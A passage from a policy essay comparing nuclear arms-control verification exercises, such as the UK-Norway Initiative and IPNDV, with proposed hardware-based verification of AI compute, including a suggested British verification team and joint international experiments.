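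Monitoring chips is nevertheless less effective than monitoring uranium in some ways. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. Someone could also release the weights of a finished model, and anyone with a copy could then run it without repeating the training. Inspectors could not recover every copy. A country that obtains a bomb design, by contrast, still needs the nuclear material.

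Timing is another weak point. The nuclear inspection system took decades to build and still has gaps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that AI is advancing too quickly for governments to be comfortable with such a schedule. The 20 years that scientists spent preparing for the nuclear test ban are a good argument for starting AI research early, but not a realistic timeline for it.

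The comparison works better for the practical problems of protecting secrets and trusting equipment. AI researchers could learn from the exercises in Norway and Britain what went wrong with the seals, the access rules and the random selection of equipment, and avoid repeating those mistakes in data centers.

### Proposals for a joint AI exercise

Milton has proposed something close to an AI version of the UK-Norway Initiative. He wants Britain's AI Security Institute to set up a verification team that would first review existing pilots, including Amodo's in Sheffield. The team could try to disguise a training run as ordinary use of a model and see whether the equipment detected it. Governments, AI companies and researchers would then take part in international experiments in 2027. Britain could hold some of them in its own data centers, as it ran mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive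 sites around 1990.

In the earlier program, the two governments ran the exercises and VERTIC observed. Private engineers would at first run the AI pilot, and a government institute would examine it. Milton also argues that verification could give influence to a country that does not train the leading models. Britain would need a partner that has the technology inspectors most want to check, as Norway once did. Without the United States or China, the experiments could improve the equipment but reveal little about what either country would accept.

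*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that countries combine their national verification projects. Like Milton, it cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet teams measured each other's nuclear tests. The two countries had opened formal negotiations the year before, so the experiment is a good precedent for governments that already want to work together. Nonprofits trying to persuade reluctant governments are closer to NRDC's position in 1986, when it had no treaty talks to join.

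### Three tests of leverage

Three tests help show whether private work has had leverage: whether it came before the government's, whether governments then committed their own resources, and whether it survived when a government lost interest. The IPNDV mostly passes these tests. NTI's study began before the State Department started planning the partnership, but American officials were advising NTI, so its work was not fully separate from the government's.

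Governments then committed their own experts, money and laboratories. The partnership also survived at least one decline in American enthusiasm for arms control. It was holding its most practical exercises so far when the United States withdrew from the 1987 missile treaty in 2019. According to NTI, it had 30 partner countries by its tenth anniversary, when more than 100 experts from 20 countries met in Geneva. Because many governments shared the work, no single one could easily end it. The partnership's survival shows that governments value the research, but they may not act on it, since the partnership has still not verified the dismantlement of a real warhead.

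The best AI example of leverage is the monitoring hardware that private donors began to fund in 2024. Much of this work came before any comparable government program, although engineers could build on security features that chip companies had developed for ordinary customers. Milton wrote in August 2026 that a joint paper with the AI Security Institute would be the first public study of such a verification scheme with a government collaborator.

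Governments have committed few resources to AI verification so far. One government pays the team that tries to defeat Lucid's equipment, and the AI Security Institute helped with the Anthropic demonstration. Neither effort is a national verification program, and Milton's article is largely a request for Britain to start one.

No government has yet taken on the AI hardware work and then abandoned it, so it is not yet known whether the work would survive that. For now, the work is more vulnerable to donors changing their minds, as many nuclear groups were when MacArthur left. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave the hardware projects one form of protection by requiring most of its grantees to publish their designs. Another team could continue the work from those designs, but it would still need to find engineers who understood them.
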